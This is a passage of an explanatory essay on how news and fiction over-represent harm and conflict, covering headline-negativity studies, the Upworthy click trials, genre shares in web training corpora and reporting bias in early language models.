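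Isch's *Death in the news* found a similar result in articles from several major American publishers between 1999 and 2020. The publishers ran one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Coverage of a given risk rose when it killed more people, but changes in the number of deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage.

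Novelty is part of the reason news reports more harm than good. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same tomorrow as today. Our World in Data adds that we learn the name, face and story of someone who dies in a rare event, but see people who die of common illnesses only as numbers.

Accidents are as sudden as murders and often as gruesome, yet they received only slightly more than their share of coverage. Suddenness alone therefore can't explain why homicide received 43 times its share. A homicide also has a culprit, whose pursuit, arrest and trial each give reporters something new to write about. The accident search was crude too (it included the word "burns"), so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds up, the news overrepresents deaths that somebody caused on purpose more than it overrepresents misfortune in general.

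### The tone of headlines

The choice of events also affects the language journalists use. Isch scored articles on a scale from −10 to 10 and found that they described sensational risks in more negative and threatening terms than chronic illnesses. Most studies of tone use headlines, which are short, plentiful and often all that people read.

Negative headlines are common in ordinary news. *Breaking the News* (Reis, Benevenuto and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 69,907 headlines from the BBC, the *Daily Mail*, the *New York Times* and Reuters, most of them from 2014. It used SentiStrength, a program that rates a text's tone from −5 to +5 and that matched human labels on 74% of a small test set. Negative headlines were the largest group at all four outlets and made up 65% of those at the *Daily Mail*.

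Tone is only a rough guide to what happened. The program gave −2 to a story about a six-seater buggy in Cambridge, apparently because the headline said the buggy confused passers-by. It gave +4 to a story about the actor Liam Neeson saving a stray dog from teenagers who were throwing stones at it, even though that headline has villains and the buggy headline has none.

David Rozado, Ruth Hughes and Jamin Halberstadt published the longest record of headline tone in 2022. They used neural language models to label the sentiment and emotion of 23 million headlines from 47 American outlets between 2000 and 2019. Headlines became more negative. The shares expressing anger, fear, disgust and sadness all grew, while the share of emotionally neutral headlines shrank. Right-leaning outlets were more negative on average throughout.

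Those two decades included wars and a financial crisis, but American newspapers also moved online during that time. Most people who see a headline inside a printed paper have already bought the paper. An online headline competes for clicks with everything else on the screen, which gives editors a reason to make it more emotional. Rozado and his co-authors measured the headlines without a matching record of events, so they can't tell how much of the trend comes from worse events and how much from a change in how newspapers write about them.

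There is less evidence from languages other than English, but it also suggests that news reports more harm than good. *Quantifying Affective Bias in Low-Resource Media* (Ameen, Islam and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, to label the main emotion in 300,000 headlines from Bengali news sites. Anger, sadness, disappointment and fear together accounted for 50.4% of the headlines, joy for 8.7%, and all the positive labels combined for about 16%. The researchers checked the model's labels against only 200 headlines that people had reviewed, and its accuracy was moderate. They didn't run the same model on English headlines, so their figures can't show whether Bengali news is gloomier than English news.

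### The Upworthy trials

Editors often defend grim headlines by saying that readers want them. That claim can be tested with the large set of data left by Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 to spread stories through social media. Its editors commonly drafted 25 headlines for a story. The site then showed some of the more promising ones to different visitors at random and counted the clicks.

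*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these randomised trials, which Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. The trials contained about 105,000 headline variants, which were shown to visitors more than 370 million times and received 5.7 million clicks. In many trials, the editors had varied only the picture. Excluding these left 12,448 trials with 53,699 different headlines. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and methods before they received this part of the data, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the result.

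The researchers used a dictionary to count the positive and negative words in each headline. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Visitors clicked on 1.39% of impressions on average, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%, or about three extra clicks per 10,000 impressions. The effect on any one visitor is tiny, but over 100 million impressions it adds up to more than 30,000 clicks.

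All the headlines in a trial led to the same story. In a trial about the end of California's ban on same-sex marriage, one headline announced that the Supreme Court had made millions of people very happy, and another predicted that in ten years people would be embarrassed that the ban had ever existed. Because both headlines were about the same event, the trials isolate the effect of wording. They don't show whether readers also prefer news of bad events.

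Sad words increased clicks and joyful words reduced them, as the researchers had predicted. They had also expected angry and fearful words to increase clicks, but fearful words reduced them and the result for angry words was inconclusive. The result for fear counts against the common explanation that people read bad news because they are alert to threats. These findings also limit what we can conclude about villains from the trials, since a headline can be sad without mentioning anyone who means harm.

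Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words (2.83% of the total) than negative ones (2.62%), as language does in general. The site presented itself as a source of positive news, and its editors evidently did not fill the headlines with the words that drew the most clicks. Word counts are also a crude measure of tone. "Pretty" was the second most common positive word, though it isn't positive in a phrase like "pretty awful". Upworthy objected that a negative word in a headline doesn't make the story negative.

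Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, partly addressed this problem by using two large language models to assess the meaning of each headline. Negative headlines still received more clicks, but positive headlines no longer received fewer, so half of the original result seems to depend on how researchers measure positivity.

### Bad news about other people

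A later study, *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), examined 43,932 headlines from the same Upworthy archive for negative language and for identity language, which draws attention to a social group. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3% and identity language alone by 5.9%. Headlines with both had a 9.9% higher click rate, close to the sum of the two.

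Rasmussen and colleagues found that headlines' negativity about an out-group, a group the reader does not belong to, raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about the reader's own group. They conclude that news companies have an incentive to disparage out-groups. The analysis is a preprint and uses the same trials as Robertson's team, so it extends their result but does not independently confirm it.

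Evidence on sharing, which is public, provides some separate support. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) reports that users were more inclined to share negative political articles when these were about opposing groups. The size of the effect varied across news sites and platforms.

People also make stories more negative in laboratory experiments where each participant retells a story to the next. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*, an article on science communication, describes one such experiment. Participants recalled more from stories with negative events than from stories with positive ones, and ambiguous events became negative as the stories were retold. Online news stories are retold in a similar way when other sites rewrite them and readers discuss them, though nobody seems to have measured how much this changes their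 tone.

### How far the Upworthy result travels

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* is the most serious challenge to the idea that negative wording attracts readers. It covers a much wider set of trials, with more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms around the world. Negative wording had no effect on average. It helped on some platforms and hurt on others, and neither the content nor the structure of the platforms explained the difference.

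The researchers then ran five experiments with 8,369 participants, which suggest that people respond to negative language differently depending on why they are reading. Those who wanted credible information took it as a sign of manipulation and were put off, but it could make a headline more appealing to people reading for enjoyment. Upworthy specialised in stories that people would share with friends, so it may well have attracted more people reading for enjoyment, though its archive doesn't record why anyone visited.

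The wider study is also a preprint, but it covers a range of platforms, so it is the better guide to news as a whole. The Upworthy results show that negative wording can win clicks on a popular site, which gives editors at such sites a reason to use more of it. A newspaper whose readers value credibility may not have that reason. If most of its headlines are negative, the cause is more likely to be the events themselves or its editors' ideas of what counts as news than its readers' clicks.

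Results at individual publishers can still resemble Upworthy's. The newsroom analytics company smartocto reports on headline tests at four titles of the Dutch-Belgian publisher DPG Media. Across all four combined, negative words influenced click rates more than any other factor. The company sells services of this kind, so its report is weaker evidence than an academic trial.

### Bodily reactions to bad news

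American explanations for why news is negative tend to focus on journalists' habits. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, point out that these habits can't easily explain why news is mostly negative worldwide. They suspected that human attention was the cause, and tested people in 17 countries on six continents.

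Participants watched BBC television news stories, some positive and some negative, while sensors recorded their skin conductance and heart rate. Skin conducts electricity better when a person sweats, so skin conductance can be used to measure arousal without relying on people's own reports. On average, participants had higher skin conductance and more variable heart rates during the negative stories.

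The bias toward negative news differed greatly from one person to the next and was not statistically significant in every country, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*. PsyPost's *Negative news evokes stronger psychophysiological reactions than positive news* notes that country of origin didn't seem to explain much of the difference between individuals. The researchers conclude that positive news has a large potential audience.

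Dubèl and colleagues repeated the skin-conductance test in 2024 with a method they had registered in advance. FORRT's database of replications lists their attempt as successful in its entry *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, but the researchers describe their support for the original finding as "suggestive evidence".

Arousal is also different from preference. A viewer may sweat at pictures of a bombing and then change the channel. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, therefore looked at what people chose. They followed about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found stable individual differences in taste for negative news. An editor who serves everyone the same front page and aims at the average reaction in Soroka's experiment will make the page more negative than many of its readers would like.

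### Reporting harm and favouring it

Journalists can fairly reply that reporting harm is their job. People need to know when their water is contaminated, but they don't need a daily notice that it is clean. Our World in Data doesn't ask newspapers to cover causes of death in proportion to how many people die from them. Its researchers expect that a newspaper which constantly covered heart disease and kidney failure would soon go out of business, and they admit that the amount they publish on each of the world's problems doesn't reflect its scale.

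This defence justifies printing bad news, but not giving a bad event more space than a good event of the same size. A rise in unemployment of half a percentage point is as informative about the economy as a fall of half a point. If the rise gets the front page and the fall gets a paragraph on page nine, the public's need to know about unemployment can't explain the difference.

Most of the research on negative news can't separate these two things. Headline studies such as Rozado's have no list of the events that editors could have chosen. The comparison of deaths with coverage has such a list, but it contains only harms, so it shows only which harms editors prefer. The Upworthy trials begin after an editor has picked the story. Soroka's team compared reactions to positive and negative stories, which may have differed in more than tone.

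Studies of economic news come closest to a like-for-like comparison of good and bad news, because economic statistics measure gains and losses on the same scale. In a 2006 study of Britain, Soroka found that media coverage responded more strongly when the economy got worse than when it improved. In a 2015 study of the German newspaper *Die Welt*, Heinz and Swinnen found about twenty times as many articles per job lost as per job created.

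The factor of twenty comes from one newspaper's coverage of one subject, and it compares events that can differ even when the number of jobs is the same. A factory that closes may end 500 jobs on a single date, while growing companies often hire a few people at a time. Losing a job also tends to change a person's life more than moving to a new one does. Some of the difference in coverage may be due to the timing that Galtung and Ruge described, and some to a reasonable judgement that job losses matter more to the people affected.

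An editor's reasons for reporting more closures than hirings matter much less for a language model's training text than for whether readers should complain, because the text contains more reports of closures whatever the reasons were.

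## How much fiction and news a training corpus holds

A genre's effect on a corpus depends partly on how much of the corpus it makes up. If news were a thousandth of a model's training text, it would hardly matter that editors report more closures than hirings. Developers now seldom set these proportions directly. Early corpora combined named sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and a set of books, so developers had to choose how much of each to include. Most training text today comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its mix of genres largely reflects what people have put online.

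### Shares of a web corpus

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, built a tool to find out what a training corpus contains. They removed junk and duplicates from 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, leaving 200 billion. They defined 24 formats, such as tutorial, product page and news article, and had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, label 100,000 sample pages. They then trained a much smaller model on those labels and used it to sort the whole corpus.

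News articles made up 9.0% of the corpus, press releases and other organisational news 3.4%, and creative writing 1.9%. The largest format was the personal blog, at 22.9%. The table of shares has no unit, but the paper's chart of the same corpus is in tokens, so these are very probably shares of tokens. A chapter of a novel is much longer than most web pages, so creative writing probably makes up less than 1.9% of the pages.

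These categories are narrow. Only a journalist's report on current events counts as a news article. Profiles, editorials and long reads count as nonfiction writing (6.6%), newspaper interviews count as transcripts, and readers' arguments under a story count as comment sections (8.3%). Creative writing covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, but film transcripts count as transcripts. News articles and creative writing make up about 11% of the corpus, and text that discusses or retells news and fiction must add a good deal more.

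The small model also makes mistakes. Where the large model was at least 75% confident of a page's format, the small one agreed with it 91.8% of the time, but only 80.5% in its worst category. These errors matter most for rare formats. If the small model had wrongly labelled 1% of all other text as creative writing, about half of the 1.9% labelled creative writing would be something else.

### How quality filters change the shares

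After the first cleaning, developers usually score each page with a program called a quality filter and keep the highest-scoring pages. Wettig and colleagues studied two widely used filters. FineWeb-Edu is a small model trained to predict another model's ratings of how educational a page is. DCLM-fasttext is a simpler program that uses pairs of neighbouring words to give higher scores to pages resembling a reference collection, which is mostly conversations with GPT-4. The researchers used each filter to select about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens.

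| Format | Web corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Organisational news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

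FineWeb-Edu reduces news and creative writing by similar proportions, but DCLM-fasttext removes a much larger share of the news. The unfiltered corpus has nearly five times as much news as creative writing, while the text that DCLM-fasttext selects has more creative writing than news. If the shares are in tokens, DCLM-fasttext keeps about 43% of the creative writing and 6.5% of the news articles, compared with 15% of the corpus as a whole. It may keep more creative writing because people often ask chatbots for stories and poems, which would make such text resemble the reference collection.

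Two developers can therefore start from the same crawl and unintentionally train on very different amounts of fiction. A developer who chose the mix of formats to raise benchmark scores might end up with hardly any fiction. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix that would most help small models on two popular tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, and arrived at one with 3.1% news articles and 0.3% creative writing.

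Filtering can reduce the share of news articles in a corpus without reducing the amount of text about subjects in the news. Wettig and colleagues also sorted the corpus by topic and found that DCLM-fasttext raised the share of text about politics from 7.9% to 12.4%, while cutting news articles by more than half. Comment sections and blogs may account for some of the increase. Crime and law made up 3.1% of the original corpus, 2.2% after filtering with FineWeb-Edu and 3.3% after filtering with DCLM-fasttext.

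The filters also choose among the documents within each format, which the table can't show. When the researchers picked documents at random but matched FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats, they recovered 84% of its average benchmark gain. The same procedure recovered only 35% for DCLM-fasttext, so much of that filter's effect depends on which documents it picks within the mix. The researchers didn't look at whether it favours gentler or grimmer stories.

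### Books and undisclosed corpora

Most novels aren't free to read online, so a web crawl contains less fiction than a library does. Some developers have added books separately. In 2020 OpenAI reported that two collections of books supplied 16% of GPT-3's training text. The Pile, an open corpus from the same year, was about 15% books. Books made up 4.5% of the training text for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, and Meta trained the model on them about twice. These figures include textbooks and biographies as well as novels.

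A collection of books can also have an unusual mix of genres. Researchers assembled BookCorpus in 2015 from about 11,000 free self-published books on the website Smashwords. OpenAI later used it to train the first GPT model, and Google used it to train BERT. Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent audited it in 2021 and found that thousands of the files were duplicates. About 26% of the books were romances and 14% were fantasy, while thrillers, mysteries and horror together made up about 16%. The vampire category had about 600 books, more than horror. With so many romances, the collection may have contained less murder than a typical shelf of bestsellers.

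The companies behind the most widely used assistants don't publish what their current models trained on, but court cases have revealed a little. In June 2025 an American judge found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, had bought and scanned millions of printed ones, and had trained models on some of them. Nobody can work out from those numbers what share of the training text was fiction, because that depends on the size of the rest of the corpus, what the filters removed and how often the developer repeated the books. OpenAI has licensing deals with news publishers, but the share of news in its training text is uncertain for the same reasons.

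Outsiders can sometimes infer part of the mix of text in a private corpus. Wettig and colleagues cite Hayase and others, who recovered information about private corpora from the rules that models use to split text into tokens. But a developer may derive those rules from different text than it uses for training. The shares of fiction and news in open corpora are therefore the best available guide, though they could differ greatly from the shares in any particular commercial model's training data.

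### Conflict and inner viewpoint in Dolma

A corpus's share of fiction doesn't show how much of its text is about conflict, since a poem about a lake and a chapter about a stabbing both count as creative writing. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) examines the content itself in Dolma, an open corpus of more than three trillion tokens. It treats narrative as a matter of degree and rates three-sentence passages on eleven features, nine of them on a scale from 1 to 5.

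Conflict is one of the nine. A passage scores 1 if it contains no opposition or tension, 3 if conflict is noticeable but not dominant, and 5 if it is about little else. In the examples the researchers wrote for their labelling models, a passage where two people disagree about a route and then barely talk for an hour scores 3, and one where two people have argued for hours while bystanders stare scores 5.

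The definition of conflict is broad enough to include struggles with oneself, institutions, the physical environment and technology, so a passage about a man angry at his printer could score as high as one about a mugging. Like Greimas's opponent, conflict in this sense does not require ill will. A high score shows only that someone meets resistance, so it is weaker evidence for adversarial scripts than a count of threats or deceptions would be.

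Focalization measures how much the reader experiences events through one character's mind. A bare statement that a woman walked through a crowd scores 1, while a passage in which she scans the faces, certain that someone is watching her, scores 5.

The researchers produced the ratings in three stages:

1. One of them rated 400 passages by hand, and colleagues rated some of the same passages as a check.
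2. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, rated 5,000 more.
3. They trained a small classifier, NarraBERT, to imitate Gemma's ratings and ran it on 2.94 million passages from about 785,000 documents.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the 100 passages that two people rated, alpha was 0.77 for conflict and 0.79 for focalization, and their ratings typically differed by about two thirds of a point. Gemma's ratings agreed with the human ratings almost as well, at 0.75 and 0.76. NarraBERT's ratings were just as close to the human ones on focalization (0.78) but less close on conflict (0.61). The large-scale results are therefore noisier for conflict than for focalization.

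The sample also contains far more narrative than Dolma does. The researchers began with about 17 million passages, scored each with a program that detects narrative, and drew three quarters of the final sample from passages scored as more likely than not to be narrative. They left out code, mathematics and scientific papers. The results can show that one kind of text has more conflict than another, but not what percentage of Dolma is about conflict, and Johnson and colleagues warn against using them to estimate that percentage.

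Several of the features are correlated. Passages with a strong inner viewpoint also tend to describe emotions and thoughts, and the researchers combined these features into a score for interiority. Conflict tends to appear with changes in a character's condition and a high density of events. The researchers combined these three features with references to particular times and places into a score they call grounded eventfulness. A third score, storyworld texture, covers physical and sensory detail.

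To compare kinds of text, they calculated the share of each kind's documents that fell in the top quarter of the sample on each score. A kind that scored no differently from the rest would have 25% of its documents there.

| Kind of text | Interiority | Grounded eventfulness | Storyworld texture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | over half in the top quarter | few | few |
| Project Gutenberg | over half in the top quarter | moderate | high |
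| Crime and law pages | almost none | among the highest | almost none |
| Wikipedia | almost none | among the highest | almost none |

Project Gutenberg is a free library, mostly of books whose American copyright has expired. It includes many of the Victorian novels in the survey by Carroll and colleagues. Web pages about literature and social life also score high on interiority. Pages about politics and history resemble those about crime and law in that they describe many dated events and hardly any inner life.

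The study's example of an eventful passage comes from a page about crime and reports a case at Norwich Magistrates Court, in which a woman demanded to know who had her handbag and then punched another woman in the face. The report mentions the blood, the verdict and a doorman's testimony, but not what the attacker was thinking. In the example of high interiority, a narrator in a café holds an empty cup while a man screams, and insists that it wasn't their fault. Somebody is hurt in both passages, but only the second shows a reader or a model the thoughts of a person who may be to blame.

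In the study, old books often describe what people think and feel, while writing about crime describes many events but almost never anyone's thoughts. This partly supports the idea that models learn about characters from fiction and about events from news. If that idea is right, a model would learn from novels how a poisoner reasons, and from newspapers what poisoners do and what sentences they get.

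But Reddit scores as high on interiority as Project Gutenberg, and most of its users are writing about their own lives. A model can learn how people experience jealousy from a forum thread as well as from a novel. Wikipedia is as eventful as writing about crime, and its articles are neither fiction nor daily news. Other large sources of text can therefore fill the role that this theory gives to fiction and news.

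The study also has no category for news. About 18% of its passages came from a collection of news pages, but the researchers sorted all Common Crawl text by topic, so a trial report is grouped with a solicitor's advice page, and a football report with a fitness blog. The crime and politics categories are only stand-ins for news, and they probably exaggerate how much news is about conflict.

Reddit's low score for eventfulness is also misleading, because the score rises with dates and place names, which people seldom include when they write about a quarrel at home. One Reddit passage that the researchers print recalls abuse and violence in the writer's childhood and a decision to forgive the person responsible, but it mentions no year or town. A ranking on conflict alone could place Reddit much higher.

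Documents of the same kind also differ widely. On average, the features varied 87% as much within a category as across the whole sample, and Reddit's documents varied slightly more than the whole sample did. Doubling the amount of Reddit text would add many first-person accounts of distress, but also many requests for tattoo ideas. Johnson and colleagues did not train language models on different mixtures, so their results describe the text but not its effect on behaviour.

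### Pleasant words and unpleasant plots

Even in text with so much trouble in it, the words people use are slightly happy on average. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2015), Peter Dodds, Christopher Danforth and colleagues examined 24 bodies of text in ten languages, including books, newspapers, tweets, film subtitles, song lyrics and web pages. They took about 10,000 of the most common words in each language and had about fifty native speakers rate each word from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest). In all 24 bodies of text, the median word scored above the neutral point of 5.

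Film subtitles and newspapers are on that list, so the same text can have a violent plot and a cheerful vocabulary. For example, the invented sentence "The beloved teacher was found dead in the garden of her beautiful home on her birthday" has five pleasant words (beloved, garden, beautiful, home and birthday) and one unpleasant one (dead). A program that averages word scores would rate it as happy, even though it reports a death, and possibly a murder.

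Bad events can shape a story while taking up few of its words. Writers often need pleasant words to make a misfortune matter. A novelist shows what the victim loved before taking it away, and a reporter quotes neighbours on how kind the victim was. Much of the rest of a thriller consists of greetings, meals and thanks.

Unpleasant words also tend to be more informative. In information theory, a word with probability p in its context carries −log₂ p bits, so a word with a probability of one in a thousand carries about ten bits and one with a probability of one in ten carries about three. In 2012 David Garcia and two colleagues found that negative words are rarer than positive ones and carry more information on average. If "asleep" replaced "dead" in the sentence about the teacher, the sentence would no longer report a crime.

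In the 2015 study, people rated each word in isolation, so "happy" got the same score even where the text said "not happy". The median also counted each word once, however often people use it. The study shows that languages have more pleasant common words than unpleasant ones, which could be true whether murders are rare or common in the stories. Positive words also slightly outnumbered negative ones in Upworthy's headlines, but neither result is evidence that training text describes a peaceful world.

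### How a small share can supply most of the violence

Fiction and news could supply much of a corpus's violence even at 11% of the text. Suppose that 20% of fiction and news passages contain violence, compared with 2% of all other passages. These rates are invented, because no study has measured them in a training corpus. Of 10,000 passages of equal length, 1,100 are fiction or news, and 220 of those are violent. The other 8,900 include 178 violent ones. Fiction and news therefore supply 220 of the 398 violent passages, or about 55%.

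In general, if fiction and news make up a share s of the text, with a rate of violence v, and the rest has a rate u, their share of the violent passages is

sv / (sv + (1 − s)u).

In the table below, the invented rates stay the same and only the share of fiction and news changes. The first three rows use the measured shares of news articles and creative writing, and the last is for a hypothetical developer who adds many novels.

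| Fiction and news in the corpus | Passages with violence | Share of those from fiction and news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.0% (after FineWeb-Edu) | 3.4% | 47% |
| 9.3% (after DCLM-fasttext) | 3.7% | 51% |
| 11% (unfiltered web corpus) | 4.0% | 55% |
| 20% (with novels added) | 5.6% | 71% |

The share of violent passages that comes from fiction and news depends heavily on how violent the rest of the text is. If fiction and news make up 11% of the text, they supply most of the violent passages only if violence is more than about eight times as common in them as in the rest. If violence appeared in 5% of other passages instead of 2%, fiction and news would supply only a third of the violent passages. The 5% figure is plausible because the other text includes accounts of wars, guides to shooting games, comments on murder trials and posts from people describing abuse.

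At the original rates, removing all fiction and news would cut the share of violent passages from 4% to 2%. The remaining violent passages would come from text such as history pages, game guides and Reddit threads.

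## From what is often written to what a model expects

A corpus records what people chose to write about, so finding violence in 4% of its passages doesn't show how common violence is in life. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting that writing, whether or not it reflects how often things happen. The model may still learn that most quarrels end quietly, if other parts of the text let it correct for what writers leave out and if it expects different things from thrillers and office correspondence.

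### The arithmetic of reporting bias

Suppose that events of type i make up a share rᵢ of everything that happens, and that somebody writes about each one with probability sᵢ. The share of type i among the events that reach text is then

tᵢ = rᵢsᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all types of event. If people wrote about every type at the same rate, the s terms would cancel and text would match life. Reporting bias is the gap between tᵢ and rᵢ.

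Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 out of a million disputes end in a killing and the rest end peacefully. Writers cover half of the killings and one in 1,000 of the peaceful settlements. The resulting text describes 500 killings and 999 peaceful settlements, so about a third of the disputes in it end in a killing.

The same calculation is simpler with odds. The real odds of a killing are 1 to 999, and a killing is 500 times as likely as a settlement to be written about, so the odds in the text are 500 to 999. Anyone who knew the factor of 500 could divide by it to recover the real odds. But the text gives only the product of the real odds and this factor. It would contain the same mix of killings and settlements if about a third of disputes ended in death and people wrote about every dispute equally often. More text of the same kind wouldn't help a model distinguish these two cases.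 It needs other information, such as a table of crime statistics.

The formula counts each event at most once. A single murder can produce hundreds of articles, so for a real corpus, s should be the average number of mentions per event, which can be greater than one.

### Murder, breathing and plane crashes

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) illustrated the gap with word counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006.

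| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
| --- | --- |
| spoke | 11,578,000 |
| murdered | 2,844,000 |
| breathed | 725,000 |
| hugged | 610,000 |
| blinked | 391,000 |
| was late | 369,000 |
| was on time | 24,000 |

Everyone breathes thousands of times a day and hardly anyone commits a murder, yet "murdered" appears nearly four times as often as "breathed".

Gordon and Van Durme trace this to two habits. People leave out what their listeners can already assume, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, and they write about what interests others. They don't usually mention a trivial event, such as a scratch on someone's arm, even if it is rare. But they may report an unsurprising event if it matters to people. A report on a forest fire covers the houses and people lost but not the chipmunks. A killing is both unusual and important to people, so it is likely to be written about.

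Crashes show how large the effect can get. American cars had about 4.3 million crashes in 2006 and planes had 83, counting any event that damaged the plane. The web text mentioned car crashes or accidents 1.7 million times and plane crashes or accidents about 604,000 times. That is 0.4 mentions per car crash and about 7,300 per plane crash, or roughly 18,000 times as many. The true ratio could be very different, since the text also covers other years, other countries and crashes in films.

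Reporting bias can also favour good events. "Won the race" appears more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. People also write about winning an Academy Award over three times as often as about being nominated for one. Negativity bias is therefore only one source of reporting bias, and a model that treated frequency in text as frequency in the world would overestimate how often people win Academy Awards as well as how often they are murdered.

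The way researchers process text can change the bias again. Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims such as "a person may hug a person". It produced claims about breathing more than twice as often as claims about murder, reversing the order in the raw counts. This was partly because Knext discarded any claim about murder that did not mention a victim.

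Text also contains indirect evidence of what is normal. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of a sentence in which Sally crashes her car into a tree but isn't hurt. The "but" implies that people in crashes often are hurt. Someone who complains of not having slept in days implies that people usually sleep every day. When neighbours tell a reporter that they can't believe there was a murder on their street, their disbelief suggests that murders there are rare. A model that learned from such clues could expect fewer murders in real life than a count of the word would suggest.

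### Scripts learned from newspapers

Word counts show how often an event appears in text, but an adversarial script also includes which events lead to others. In the 1970s, researchers wrote scripts by hand as structured lists of what normally happens in a situation. In the standard example, a customer enters a restaurant, sits down and asks for a menu.

Chambers and Jurafsky, in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains* (2008), built a program that learned such sequences from about a million news agency and newspaper stories. It worked out which words in a story referred to the same person and recorded what that person did or suffered. It then scored each pair of events a and b by their pointwise mutual information,

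pmi(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) measures how often the two events involve the same person. The score is high if they do so more often than their separate frequencies would predict. A further step put the events in order.

One of the chains the program learned describes a criminal prosecution. Given a person who had pleaded, admitted something and been convicted, it ranked being sentenced as the most likely other event in the story, followed by parole and the loss of a job. To test the program, Chambers and Jurafsky removed one event at a time from 69 news stories and had it rank about 9,000 candidates for the gap. The removed event ranked 1,160th on average, compared with 1,826th for a version that ignored whether events shared a participant. The program had learned a real pattern in news stories, but it was poor at predicting the missing event in any particular story.

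The paper's example is a chain of events about a dismissal, in which somebody accuses an employee, the employee argues back, and the employer dismisses them. The likely additional event is that the employee denies the accusation. Someone who loses a job in a routine reorganisation faces no such accusation, but newspapers are also less likely to report that kind of job loss.

*Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Schemas and their Participants* (Chambers and Jurafsky, 2009) extended the method to cover everyone in a story, using articles from the *New York Times*. Starting from the verb "arrest", the program grouped arresting with charging, raiding, seizing and deporting, and identified those who do these things as police, agents and authorities. From the same articles, it also grouped peeling, slicing and boiling as things people do to potatoes. Most of the twenty highest-scoring sequences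 were about business, politics, crime or food.

These chains are weaker evidence of a tilt toward conflict than they may seem. Pointwise mutual information divides out how common each event is, so the prosecution chain describes what tends to happen to defendants without implying that many people become defendants. That description is largely right. The distortion is in which situations get a script and how those situations begin. A language model also learns how common each event is in text, so it can inherit both this distortion and the one in the word counts.

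### Tests on early language models

Modern language models generalise across contexts, so they might do better than a program that counts. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards. They gave the models openings such as "The person is", scored the verbs that the models supplied, and compared the scores with published American statistics on how often people do or experience each thing in a lifetime.

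The models did better than raw word counts on some common actions, such as blinking and eating, and worse on others, such as thinking and breathing. They exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the word counts did. Shwartz and Choi measured the overall mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77. Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models amplify the bias in their training text.

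The type of training text seems to have affected which events the models overestimated. BERT overestimated how often people die, perhaps because it was trained partly on Wikipedia, where many articles are about dead people. RoBERTa was trained on web text and overestimated the frequency of newsworthy events such as murder and arrest. BERT's four highest-scoring completions of "The person" were "wins", "died", "dies" and "won", which fits the idea that writers favour memorable events over ones that are merely bad.

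Shwartz and Choi also had models continue short scenes. When a man turned on a tap, the largest GPT-2 model's continuations had water gushing out of the sink, water flowing in the bathtub, or the man's blood spraying everywhere. When a man received a parking ticket, one of its three continuations had him arrested.

The claim of amplification is less secure than the finding that the models were inaccurate. The word counts came from a separate web corpus, so some of the difference may reflect what each model was trained on. Lifetime frequency is also a strange target for a program that predicts text. A model that continued "The person is" with "breathing" in proportion to how often people breathe would be a very bad predictor of what people write. Similarly, in the tap example, few writers mention that a man turned on a tap unless something is about to happen, so trouble may be the right prediction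 for the next sentence.

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) used a cleaner comparison, testing which sentence five models rated as more probable in 1,215 nearly identical pairs, each with one plausible sentence and one implausible one. The models almost always gave a higher probability to a teacher buying a laptop than to a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent when both events were possible, such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny, but still did better than chance. Wording also affected the probabilities, and the results carried over less well to paraphrases.

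An employee returning at night with petrol, like the boy tutoring his nanny, is possible but unlikely. Reporting bias is most harmful for events of this kind. People write about them, often because they are unlikely, but nobody writes about impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, except as examples.

### Yellow bananas and larger models

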